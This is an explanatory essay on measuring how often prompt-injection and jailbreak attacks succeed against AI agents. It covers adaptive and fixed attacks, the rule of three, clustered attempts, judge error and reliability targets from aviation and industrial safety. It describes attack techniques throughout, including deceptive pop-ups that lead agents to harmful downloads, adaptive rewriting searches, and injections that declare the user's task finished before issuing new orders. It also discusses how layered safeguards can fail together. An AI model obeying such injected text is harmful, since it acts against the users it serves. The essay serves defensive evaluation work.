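Zhang and colleagues tested 11 defence set-ups on an agent that reads a page's clickable elements as well as a screenshot, and 10 on an agent that receives only screenshots. Their attacks were pop-ups with ordinary wording, such as a request to sign in again, whose buttons led to a harmful page or download. Averaged over the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded in 92% of runs on both agents, while fixed versions of the same pop-ups succeeded in 81% on the first and 78% on the second. The average gain from adaptation was limited because most of the defences barely worked even against the fixed pop-ups. Adaptation had its clearest effect against SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, where it raised the success rate on the first agent from 15.9% to 80.6%.

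An older set of pop-ups stated the harmful request openly, and four of the defences, including SnapGuard, reduced the pop-ups' success rate to zero on the first agent. Against one of those four, a detector called WARD-0.8B, the new fixed pop-ups succeeded in 88.7% of runs. A fixed test can therefore mislead because its attacks are out of date, even when no attacker adapts to the defence.

The researchers then retrained a larger WARD detector on their own attack pages and tested it, again against the fixed pop-ups. None of the pop-ups succeeded, but the detector wrongly flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one agent and 77% for the other. Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. About 90% of the fixed pop-ups succeeded against it without a defence, so the absolute rates probably don't apply to the strongest commercial agents.

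Jailbreak research on those commercial models also finds a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) sent 7,826 harmful requests to Anthropic's models and counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed that it was. Six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. A search that kept rewriting each request in response to the model's replies succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% to Fable 5. On Fable 5.1, which Franco tested later with a different attacker model, the search succeeded on 8.8%.

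The apparent fiftyfold difference for Opus 4.8 compares rates with different denominators. Franco counts each disguise as a separate attempt but counts a whole search, which can send many prompts, as one attempt. Even if every successful disguise had worked on a different request, the disguises would have succeeded on only about 1% of the requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of those to Fable 5. The search therefore succeeded on at least eight times as many requests for Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as many for Fable 5.

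Feedback explains only part of an adaptive attacker's advantage. Much of it may come from writing something the model has not seen. More than half of the search's successes against both Fable models came at its first step, before the attacker had learned much from failure. Another method used a single persuasive version of each request and no feedback. It succeeded on 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1, nearly as many as the full search, but on only 0.4% of requests to Fable 5.

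These percentages do not carry over to agents. A jailbreaker is the user and reads every refusal, while someone who plants text on a web page may never find out what the agent did. Franco also left out the filters and monitoring that surround a commercial product. But agent developers can likewise train a model against the attacks they already know, and a test made of those attacks will then mostly measure whether the training worked.

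### Successes that kept coming

For each model in the Gray Swan competition, Dziemian and colleagues plotted the cumulative number of successful attacks against the number of attempts. The lines stayed close to straight for every model over three weeks of attacks. They should have flattened if participants had been using up a limited stock of weaknesses.

However, the plot counts different texts, and many texts can exploit the same weakness. After 12,000 tries, participants had broken Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. They had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The steady growth shows that attackers kept finding texts that worked, but not that they would eventually have broken Opus 4.5 in the other 24 scenarios.

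### Do these tests exaggerate the danger?

Damianakis and Psounis, like Anthropic, think their tests make attacks easier than they are in practice, because a real attacker rarely knows how the victim has set up the agent and risks being caught with each failed attempt. Both assumptions are true of only some deployments.

An attacker's ignorance protects an agent most when the attack depends on private details. Some attacks in the competition needed the exact identifier of an email or the name of a tool, which participants could see in the conversation. A stranger attacking a company's internal agent would have to discover these details first. But someone attacking a popular product can buy a subscription and study everything except the victim's own data and settings.

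Many attacks do not need the private details. Zhang and colleagues used the same six pop-ups on all ten websites, whether the user wanted a hotel, a tutor or a news summary. The pop-ups succeeded in about 90% of runs without a defence, although somebody who knew nothing about the user's task could have written them. Dziemian and colleagues found a template that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Developers can also measure how well attacks work without private details by withholding them in a test, as in Google's method.

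An attacker's risk of detection depends on where the failed attempts happen. A company that reviews blocked injections may stop a series of hostile emails early, but failures on a public web page are spread across many users, each of whom sees at most one. If the attacker practices in private, the victim sees none of the failures.

Practising on a different company's model, or on an open model at home, would also hide the search from the target's provider, but it works only if the attack transfers to the target. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44% to 81% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attackers can therefore prepare against a strong model and use the results on weaker ones, but the reverse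 rarely works. The developers of the most robust models can best argue that attackers must experiment on their product, where the developers might notice.

Zhang and colleagues also found high transfer rates. Pop-ups they had optimised against Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded in 84% to 95% of runs on two other models, averaged across the defences. But the same pages succeeded about as often on those models with no defence, so the high rates may reflect how vulnerable the models were more than the value of preparing an attack on another model.

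The injections that Chen and colleagues collected are the best evidence for the developers' position. Their browser agent had flagged or sampled more than a million suspicious pages over about a year, and a panel of models classified about 58,000 of them as containing real injections. When the researchers replayed a sample of these texts, including some from an earlier benchmark, the injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. The typical attack on the web currently seems to be far weaker than the attacks in an adaptive test.

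There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Chen and colleagues found the injections with a classifier and a list of suspicious phrases, so the sample probably lacks the subtle ones that a skilled attacker would write. Their program also made most of the sampled injections work within 64 attempts against six of the seven agents, so a capable attacker could make most of a typical attacker's injections work against most of the agents tested with a few dozen automated rewrites.

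### What a measured rate can bound

Dziemian and colleagues overstate their results when they call them an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. Participants had unusually good information, and the organisers asked providers to turn off their filters, both of which raise the attack success rate. But participants also had only three weeks, varied widely in skill and were still finding new successful texts at the end, so a better attacker could have done more. Damianakis and Psounis are more careful, saying that their results neither estimate real-world risk nor show the limit of what other attackers could achieve.

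Even an adaptive attacker can miss an easy attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker presumably spent its attempts on other techniques. Their program is designed to try 132 variations of 34 techniques. Against an open Qwen model, it found a working injection for more than 90% of the techniques, while no rival program they ran exceeded 65%. If a developer fixes whatever a narrower attacker finds, the measured success rate will fall, but many other attacks will still work.

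The reported rate also depends on how well the testers prepare their attacker. Longer training raised the Shade attacker's success rate against Opus 5 more than thirtyfold. Companies' published figures can differ even more in what they measure. VentureBeat compared OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which corresponds to an attack success rate of about 3.7%, with the 31.5% that Anthropic reported for its browser agent without safeguards. OpenAI had used known attacks on one kind of task, while Anthropic had used an adaptive attacker, so the agent with the lower rate might be the more vulnerable one.

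If testers don't state the attacker's knowledge, feedback and resources, the measured attack success rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate after release, because real attackers may be weaker or stronger than the one in the test. If testers do state them, the rate is a lower bound only on what an attacker with the same knowledge, feedback and resources could achieve in the same scenarios. Sampling error aside, that attacker could repeat the test's attacks and do at least as well. A developer who believes real attackers have less can also test with a more limited attacker and publish both rates. An upper bound would need an argument that covers untried attacks, such as a proof that text from outside cannot trigger the harmful action.

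## How much testing a low rate requires

Even if an attacker with stated knowledge, feedback and resources fails every attempt in a test, its true success rate may still be above zero, because a rare success may not have come up. How high the rate could plausibly be depends on the number of attempts, and showing that it is very low takes more attempts than any of the Anthropic tests described so far contain.

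### What zero successes can rule out

As in the retry formula, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate per attempt. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest p that remains is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

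p ≈ 3/n

When no attempts succeed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 attempts without a success, the bound is about 1%. This means that if the true rate were above 1%, at least 95% of tests this long would have produced a success. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what one believed before the test.

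Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 independent attempts with no successes. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 if one attack succeeds and 6.3 if two do.

| Rate to support | Attempts needed, no successes | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

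A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit in the last row, has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 attempts. Even at 1 in 100,000, the chance is 26%. Reliability engineers face the same difficulty with software that must almost never fail.

A developer also cannot keep patching the agent and rerunning the test until a run has no successful attacks. If the patches don't work and the attack success rate stays at 1 in 10,000, each run of 30,000 attempts still has a 5% chance of having none. After 14 runs, there is about a 50% chance that at least one had no successful attacks.

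### Attempts that fail together

In July 2026, Anthropic tested Opus 5 inside its Claude Cowork product on 129 browser environments kept out of training. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, and Anthropic chose environments in which the agent was certain to see them. A program in each environment checked whether the injection had worked. The agent ran with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which flags suspicious incoming content and separately blocks dangerous actions. The attacker made ten attempts in each environment, 1,290 in all, and none succeeded.

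If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.23%. But the ten attempts at each scenario share a web page, a task, a set of tools and probably some of the attacker's ideas, so they tend to succeed or fail together, which statisticians call clustering. In the extreme case, the first attempt at a scenario settles the outcome of the other nine, so those nine add no information. If the 129 scenarios were still independent of each other, the upper bound would then be 3/129, or about 2.3%.

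The 2.3% bound is safer because it holds no matter how closely the ten attempts are related. It is an upper bound on the share of such scenarios that this attacker would break within ten attempts, and the attempt-level success rate cannot exceed that share.

The same test without safeguards shows how strongly successes can cluster. The attacker succeeded in 3.70% of attempts. If those successes had been spread randomly across scenarios, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one, but only 11 did. In those 11, roughly 43% of attempts succeeded.

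The effective sample size is the number of independent attempts that would carry as much information as the clustered ones. With n attempts in total and m per scenario, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if attempts at the same scenario are no more alike than attempts at different ones, and 1 if they always end the same way. In the run without safeguards, ρ must have been between about 0.35, if the 11 scenarios were equally weak, and 0.83, if a few accounted for nearly all the successes. At those values, 1,290 attempts are worth only about 310 or 150 independent ones, and a clean result supports a bound of roughly 1% or 2%. Using these values for the run with safeguards assumes that clustering was similar there, which a test without any successes can't reveal.

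More attempts at the same scenarios would help very little. With ρ at 0.35, unlimited attempts at the 129 scenarios would provide no more information than about 370 independent attempts. Opus 5 also had a clean result with extended reasoning off. Including that result doubles the number of attempts but adds no new scenarios.

Ignoring clustering can produce an upper bound that is too low. If Anthropic had left the one weak scenario out of its July computer-use test, it would have seen no successes in 2,600 attempts, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.12%. The rate with that scenario included was 0.54%.

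### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Attempts in different scenarios can also be related, when many differently worded attacks use the same technique. This matters for training as well as testing. Developers often collect the injections that worked in red-teaming and train the agent to ignore them, hoping that a larger collection will strengthen its defence.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., November 2026), a study from three universities in Canada, China and Sweden, tested that assumption. The researchers ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods not used in the training. Two of these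 methods rewrote the injection repeatedly, making about 250 attempts per task.

The researchers did the same with Llama-3.1-8B and trained each model in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation of recorded good behaviour. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three methods broke.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's smaller collection | PISmith's larger collection |
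|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but the final test had only 40 tasks, and three of the four gaps are only one or two tasks. For Llama, the collections were nearly the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 injections. Even the largest gap, 47.5% against 27.5%, has a rough 95% interval from −1 to +41 percentage points if we treat the two results as separate samples. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) points out that the researchers picked tasks that simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected Qwen model, which partly explains why the absolute rates are high. The study is a good reason not to assume that more successful attacks make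 better training data, but it is weak evidence that they make worse data.

He and colleagues think the extra injections were mostly rewordings. RL-Hammer can reward its attacker for variety, but it measures variety by differences in the text. Its developers had found that the attacker could earn the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words.

To compare more than the attacks' wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection diverted the agent. They then reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring techniques, such as announcing that the user's task is finished before issuing new instructions, or presenting the attacker's goal as an item on a to-do list. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques collected so far explained a separate set of attacks. If an attacker had kept finding relevant new techniques, its score should have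 kept rising. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after about 50 of its 250 training steps. A third attacker, which the researchers rewarded for using new techniques, reached about 0.60. These scores support the explanation, but they rely on a language model's grading and a single family of outside attacks, and they don't measure how many distinct techniques each collection held.

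Duplication weakens a clean test result in the same way. Suppose an agent resists 30,000 attempts that are all rewordings of 20 techniques. If those 20 are a random sample of the techniques attackers might use, the test rules out only a success rate above about 14% across techniques. He et al. also trained agents on the more varied attacks, and adaptive attackers then succeeded on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks. Where they succeeded on none, the upper bound on their success rate is still about 7%.

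### When two rates can be compared

Developers also use attack success rates to claim that one agent is safer than another, or than its predecessor. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats each measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, the attacker's goals and the conditions the attacker works under. A comparison is sound if the two probabilities are the same kind of quantity and each test estimates its probability accurately. In practice, the tests need the same attacker goals, the same way of combining attempts, and judges whose errors are known.

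Their main example of mismatched attempts comes from jailbreak research. An earlier study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. For each request, the study generated 392 responses with its own method and judged the most promising one, but judged only a single response for the rival. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%. The 58-point gap may therefore be due more to the number of tries than to the method.

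Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 unaltered requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had reached 88% with about as many tries. The two studies didn't use identical judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either. Still, an elaborate attack has to be compared with simple repetition before anyone credits its design for its success.

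Some of the requests in that set were also not clearly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests in the political activities category, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if the model had complied. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

### A judge that errs one time in a hundred

At low rates, small errors in judging which attacks succeeded can outweigh the real successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

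TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

Suppose a judge detects every real success but has a false positive rate of 1%, and the agent's true attack success rate is 0.1%. In 10,000 attempts, there will be about 10 real successes and 100 false ones, for a measured rate of 1.1%. If the developer then cuts the true rate tenfold, to 0.01%, the measured rate falls only to 1.01%.

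Testers who know the judge's error rates can solve the formula for α, but they need to know those rates very precisely. If the false positive rate in this example could be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.1%, the corrected attack success rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.2%. Estimating the false positive rate that precisely would take about 38,000 attempts already known to have failed. Checking the 110 attempts the judge flagged by hand takes much less work.

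Checking flagged attempts doesn't reveal successes that the judge missed. If the judge recognises only 80% of successes, a clean result in 30,000 attempts supports a rate of 1 in 8,000, not 1 in 10,000.

A judge can also make different kinds of errors on different agents, so its overall accuracy is not enough to justify comparing their measured rates. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but because its errors differ, the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

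Anthropic's browser test avoids much of this by using a program to check what happened in the environment. A judge with a 1% false positive rate would have flagged about 13 of the 1,290 attempts even if none had worked, so false alarms must be rare. The program could still miss harmful actions it wasn't written to detect.

### Testing OpenAI's 97.13% against these conditions

*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's October safety report on two ChatGPT models, covers prompt injection. According to 鲍's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Sol scored 97.13% and Luna 95.80% on indirect injection, where the attack arrives in content the agent reads. If these scores are the share of attacks that failed, the attack success rates are 2.87% and 4.20%. The scores are for the October models, which predate OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card*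 (2026).

The percentage alone does not show how OpenAI combined attempts, which affects what it means. If 2.87% is the success rate of a single attempt, an attacker with ten attempts could succeed up to 25% of the time on average. If it is the share of scenarios that an attacker broke after many attempts, it already includes the retries. The 1.33-point gap between Sol and Luna could easily be noise if each model faced 1,000 independent attempts, and it would take about 1,500 each to distinguish the gap from noise.

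The goals differ even between scores in the same report. Sol also scored 99.99% on what OpenAI calls instruction hierarchy, which is whether a model follows instructions with more authority when other text conflicts with them. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) subtracts the injection score from this one and treats the 2.86-point difference as a gap that attacks get through. The difference has no clear meaning because the two tests involve different attacks and kinds of failure.

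The judge's errors could make the measured rate too high or too low. If OpenAI's judge wrongly counted 1% of failed attacks as successes, Sol's true rate would be about 1.9%. If it missed a fifth of the successful ones and made no other errors, the true rate would be about 3.6%.

Sol's score can't be ranked against Anthropic's browser results, because the attackers and tasks were different. OpenAI tested both GPT-6 and its predecessor, but those results are comparable only if it used the same scenarios and an equally strong attacker in August and October. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. If the tests were comparable, Sol improved with GPT-6 and Luna got worse.

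鲍 reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming model, in the GPT-6 tests. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6, which made GPT-5.6 highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 the same way, GPT-6's score may mostly reflect resistance to the techniques GPT-Red uses most. He and colleagues suspected the same weakness in their own comparison.

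In July, The Hacker News (2026) quoted OpenAI as describing several of its indirect injection benchmarks as "saturated", with accuracy above 97%. Saturated benchmarks are no longer much use for ranking the best models, but a 3% attack success rate would still be 300 times the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent attempts with no successes would support.

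## Why reliability targets do not transfer directly

Engineers have long set numerical limits on failures in aircraft, chemical plants and online services, but they chose these with accidents in mind. A developer setting a permitted rate, meaning the highest attack success rate at which a given deployment is acceptable, cannot directly reuse those limits. Estimating a failure rate in the field from a test result requires assumptions that often hold for accidents but that an attacker can break.

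### How engineers choose a limit

Engineers judge how bad each kind of failure would be, assign it a maximum probability, and then show that the system stays below that maximum. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies this method to large airplanes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
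|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | about 10^−3 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10^−5 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | about 10^−7 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | about 10^−9 |

Each step up in severity cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold. Each kind of catastrophic failure is limited to one per billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective for all of an airplane's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each gets a hundredth of that allowance. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at the limit of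 one per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of suffering one particular catastrophic failure in 30 years.

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each a range of failure probabilities. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists the ranges for systems that must act at most once a year. Systems that act more often have hourly failure limits instead.

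| Level | Probability of failure each time the system has to act | Probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^−2 to 10^−1 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^−3 to 10^−2 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^−4 to 10^−3 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^−5 to 10^−4 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |

Omron's *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change* explains that the standard doesn't specify which safety integrity level a particular application needs. Engineers have to work that out from the hazards.

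The middle column applies only to systems that face at most one demand a year, so it can't be used to rate an agent that is attacked more often. At that rate of demand, a SIL 3 system should fail dangerously less than once in a thousand years. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 with the strongest safeguards succeeded in 0.08% of attempts, which would fall in the column's SIL 3 range. But if ten hostile emails a day reached an agent and each had a 0.08% chance of success, about three attacks a year would succeed.

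Online services use a looser kind of limit called an error budget, which Google's engineers popularised. A service that promises to answer 99.9% of requests correctly may fail on the other 0.1%, or 1,000 requests in a million. The team can keep releasing new features until it has used up that budget, then it pauses releases to work on reliability.

### Why tests can't confirm the strictest limits

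By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so seeing a single failure would take 1.1 million years on one computer, or 114 years on 10,000.

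Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined the shortcut of fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

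The other shortcut is redundancy, where three teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Nobody can check that by testing, because the joint failures are as rare as the failures the target allows.

Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, but two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for a hundred years, see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions fail independently. Their estimate of the system's failure rate would then be more than 300 times too low. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicted.

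Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence can change. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another thousand without failing. A 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would require a billion failure-free hours of testing first, unless the observer had strong reasons to trust the program before the test.

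A development method's good track record gives only limited assurance about its next project. If the method has met its target on all n previous projects, and the observer had no prior opinion of the method, the probability that the next project will also meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten projects, that probability is 92%. The formula assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

Certifiers know about these limits. The airliner software guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini discuss rely on good development practice instead of a numerical failure rate, because no available method could support one. Under draft guidance for the UK nuclear industry, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also states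 that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult. Engineers therefore treat the aviation figure as a design goal for software and support it with analysis and careful development, but nobody has measured it before a release.

Agent developers have one advantage, which is that testers can attack an agent far faster than hostile emails arrive. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish a very low failure rate for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected length of testing would fall from a million years to 16 days. For an agent, testing against a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes only about 30,000 independent attempts. The bigger problem is that the results may no longer apply after release.

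### Three premises between the test and the field

An engineer who uses test results to predict failures in the field normally relies on three premises:

1. Inputs do not seek out the system's weaknesses.
2. Future use resembles the use in the test.
3. Layers of protection fail independently, so that engineers can multiply their failure rates.

In ordinary use, how much a fault matters depends on how often users happen to trigger it. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Developers can reasonably leave such faults alone, but an attacker who finds the input that triggers one can supply it every time, so its rarity in ordinary use offers little protection.

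Testing with ordinary inputs also finds the rare faults last. In one command and control system, testers needed almost 12 times the total running time to make the average time between failures 3.6 times as long. The faults left after a long test are ones ordinary users rarely encounter, but they can be as useful to an attacker as the ones the testers removed.

Mechanical engineers can deal with uncertainty by overbuilding, because a bridge that holds twice its expected load will almost certainly hold the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this argument is weaker for software, which has no single scale of stress and fails under particular combinations of events. Anthropic's tests, which are deliberately generous to the attacker, therefore provide weaker assurance than the bridge's safety margin. An agent that resists a sophisticated attacker may still fail against a simple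 trick that the attacker never tried.

Reliability estimates assume that future use will resemble the test, which can be wrong even without attackers. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A developer of ordinary software can record what its users do and draw test cases from those records. Past attacks are a poorer guide to future ones. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues argue that attackers abandon approaches that have failed and invent new ones, so the mix of inputs keeps changing.

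Fixing a weakness can reduce successful attacks by less than it would reduce accidents. Suppose an agent has two weaknesses, each responsible for half of its failures. Fixing one halves the failure rate if the failures are accidents, but if they are attacks, the attackers who were exploiting it can switch to the other, and the number of successful attacks may hardly fall.

IEC 61508 leaves most of the problem of malicious action to other standards. A draft of its third edition sets requirements for such action only in hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to separate security standards for the rest. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition.

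### Do an agent's safeguards fail independently?

Multiplying failure rates can make modest safeguards look extremely strong. If a filter and a check on the agent's actions each miss one attack in 100, and their failures are independent, one attack in 10,000 will get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the combined rate is still one in 100.

Auto mode uses probes to flag suspicious content and a classifier to block dangerous actions. Anthropic says that these two layers "fail independently". They act at different points, so an attack has to get past both, but that doesn't make their failures statistically independent.

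Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately built programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others for every program. Suppose 10% of attacks are subtle, and each of two defense layers independently misses half of the subtle attacks and none of the rest. Each layer then misses 5% of all attacks. An engineer who assumed the layers' misses were independent across all attacks would expect both layers to miss 0.25%, but they both miss 2.5%, ten times as many. An attacker who sends only subtle attacks gets 25% of them through.

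Anthropic's July coding test is a partial check on a different pair of layers, the model's own resistance and the probes. The table gives attack success rates for models using extended reasoning, based on 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios.

| Model | Without probes | With probes | Share remaining | Scenarios broken, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 30% | 23, 15 |
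| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 32% | 13, 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 29% | 7, 5 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 91% | 8, 11 |

If the model and the probes failed independently, the probes would miss the same share of attacks whether or not those attacks would have worked on the model. For every model facing the same attacks, about the same share of successful attacks should therefore still succeed with the probes in place. That share is about 30% for three of the models but 91% for Mythos 5. This may be because the attacks that worked on Mythos 5 were mostly ones that the probes also miss.

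The counts are too small to be sure of the probes' effect. Out of 8,000 attempts, the percentages work out to about 45 successes without probes and 14 with them for Opus 5, and about 36 without and 33 with them for Mythos 5. More scenarios were broken on Mythos 5 with the probes on than with them off. That couldn't happen if the probes had only blocked successes within a single run, so the two columns must come from separate runs that also differ by chance.

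If every attempt were independent, the 95% range for the remaining share would be 17% to 57% for Opus 5 and 57% to 147% for Mythos 5, where a figure above 100% means more successes with the probes than without. These ranges nearly overlap. Because successes clustered, averaging at least three per broken scenario, the true ranges are wider and probably do overlap. The Mythos 5 result is a reason to doubt independence, but it doesn't disprove it.

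The agreement among the other three models doesn't prove independence either, because the system card doesn't report what share of all injections the probes missed, including those the model would have ignored anyway. A miss rate of 30% would fit independence. But if the miss rate were only 3%, a developer who multiplied the probes' failure rate by the model's would have predicted an attack success rate of 0.017% for Opus 5, about a tenth of the measured rate.

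Anthropic's browser results don't show whether the probes and the action classifier fail independently. With auto mode on, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.08%, so the two layers together let through about one in 400 of the attacks that would have fooled the model. Two layers that each let through 5% of those attacks would produce almost exactly this result if they failed independently. But the result would be the same if one layer alone let through only one in 400 and the other added nothing. Anthropic could distinguish these cases by also publishing results with only the probes on and with only the classifier on.

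Even if a test shows that two layers of defense fail independently, the result applies only to the attacks in the test. Layers that fail independently against attacks written for an unprotected model may fail together once an attacker searches for text that gets past both.

### Measuring effort instead of time

Reliability engineers usually measure how long a system runs before it fails. This measure can be meaningless for security, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues proposed replacing time with the effort an attacker spends. They count money, working time, skill and practice on a different system as effort. Effort also covers attacks in which elapsed time hardly matters, such as offering an employee a bribe.

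If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is

R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e. An owner who wants to know the number of breaches per year also has to estimate how much effort attackers will spend in a year. Littlewood and colleagues keep the two estimates apart because the first describes the system and the second describes its surroundings. Agent tests already fit this scheme if one counts effort in attempts. The chance of success within k attempts is 1 − R(k), and the attacks that reach deployed agents make up the second estimate.

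The shape of R depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the next unit of effort brings a breach when all earlier effort has failed. A constant hazard rate gives the simple retry formula. Littlewood and colleagues thought the rate might fall, because attackers try their most promising ideas first, or rise, because attackers learn from failure, and they left the question to experiments.

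Agent tests have shown both falling and rising hazard rates. On Gray Swan's benchmark of prewritten attacks, the hazard rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 3.1% on the first attempt to an average of about 1.4% over the next 14. In the *BrowseSafe++* test, where a program rewrote failed injections, the hazard rate for GPT-5.5 rose from 0.49% on the first attempt to an average of about 1.6% over the next 63. Part of that rise came from replacing an old injection with newly written ones. Still, a developer who measures only the first attempt could overestimate or underestimate the hazard rate on later attempts.

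R may also level off above zero, which would mean that some attacks fail however much effort the attacker puts in. That could happen if the agent had no tool capable of the harmful action. If it has the tool and only its training stops it from obeying the attacker, a developer has much less reason to expect R to level off above zero.

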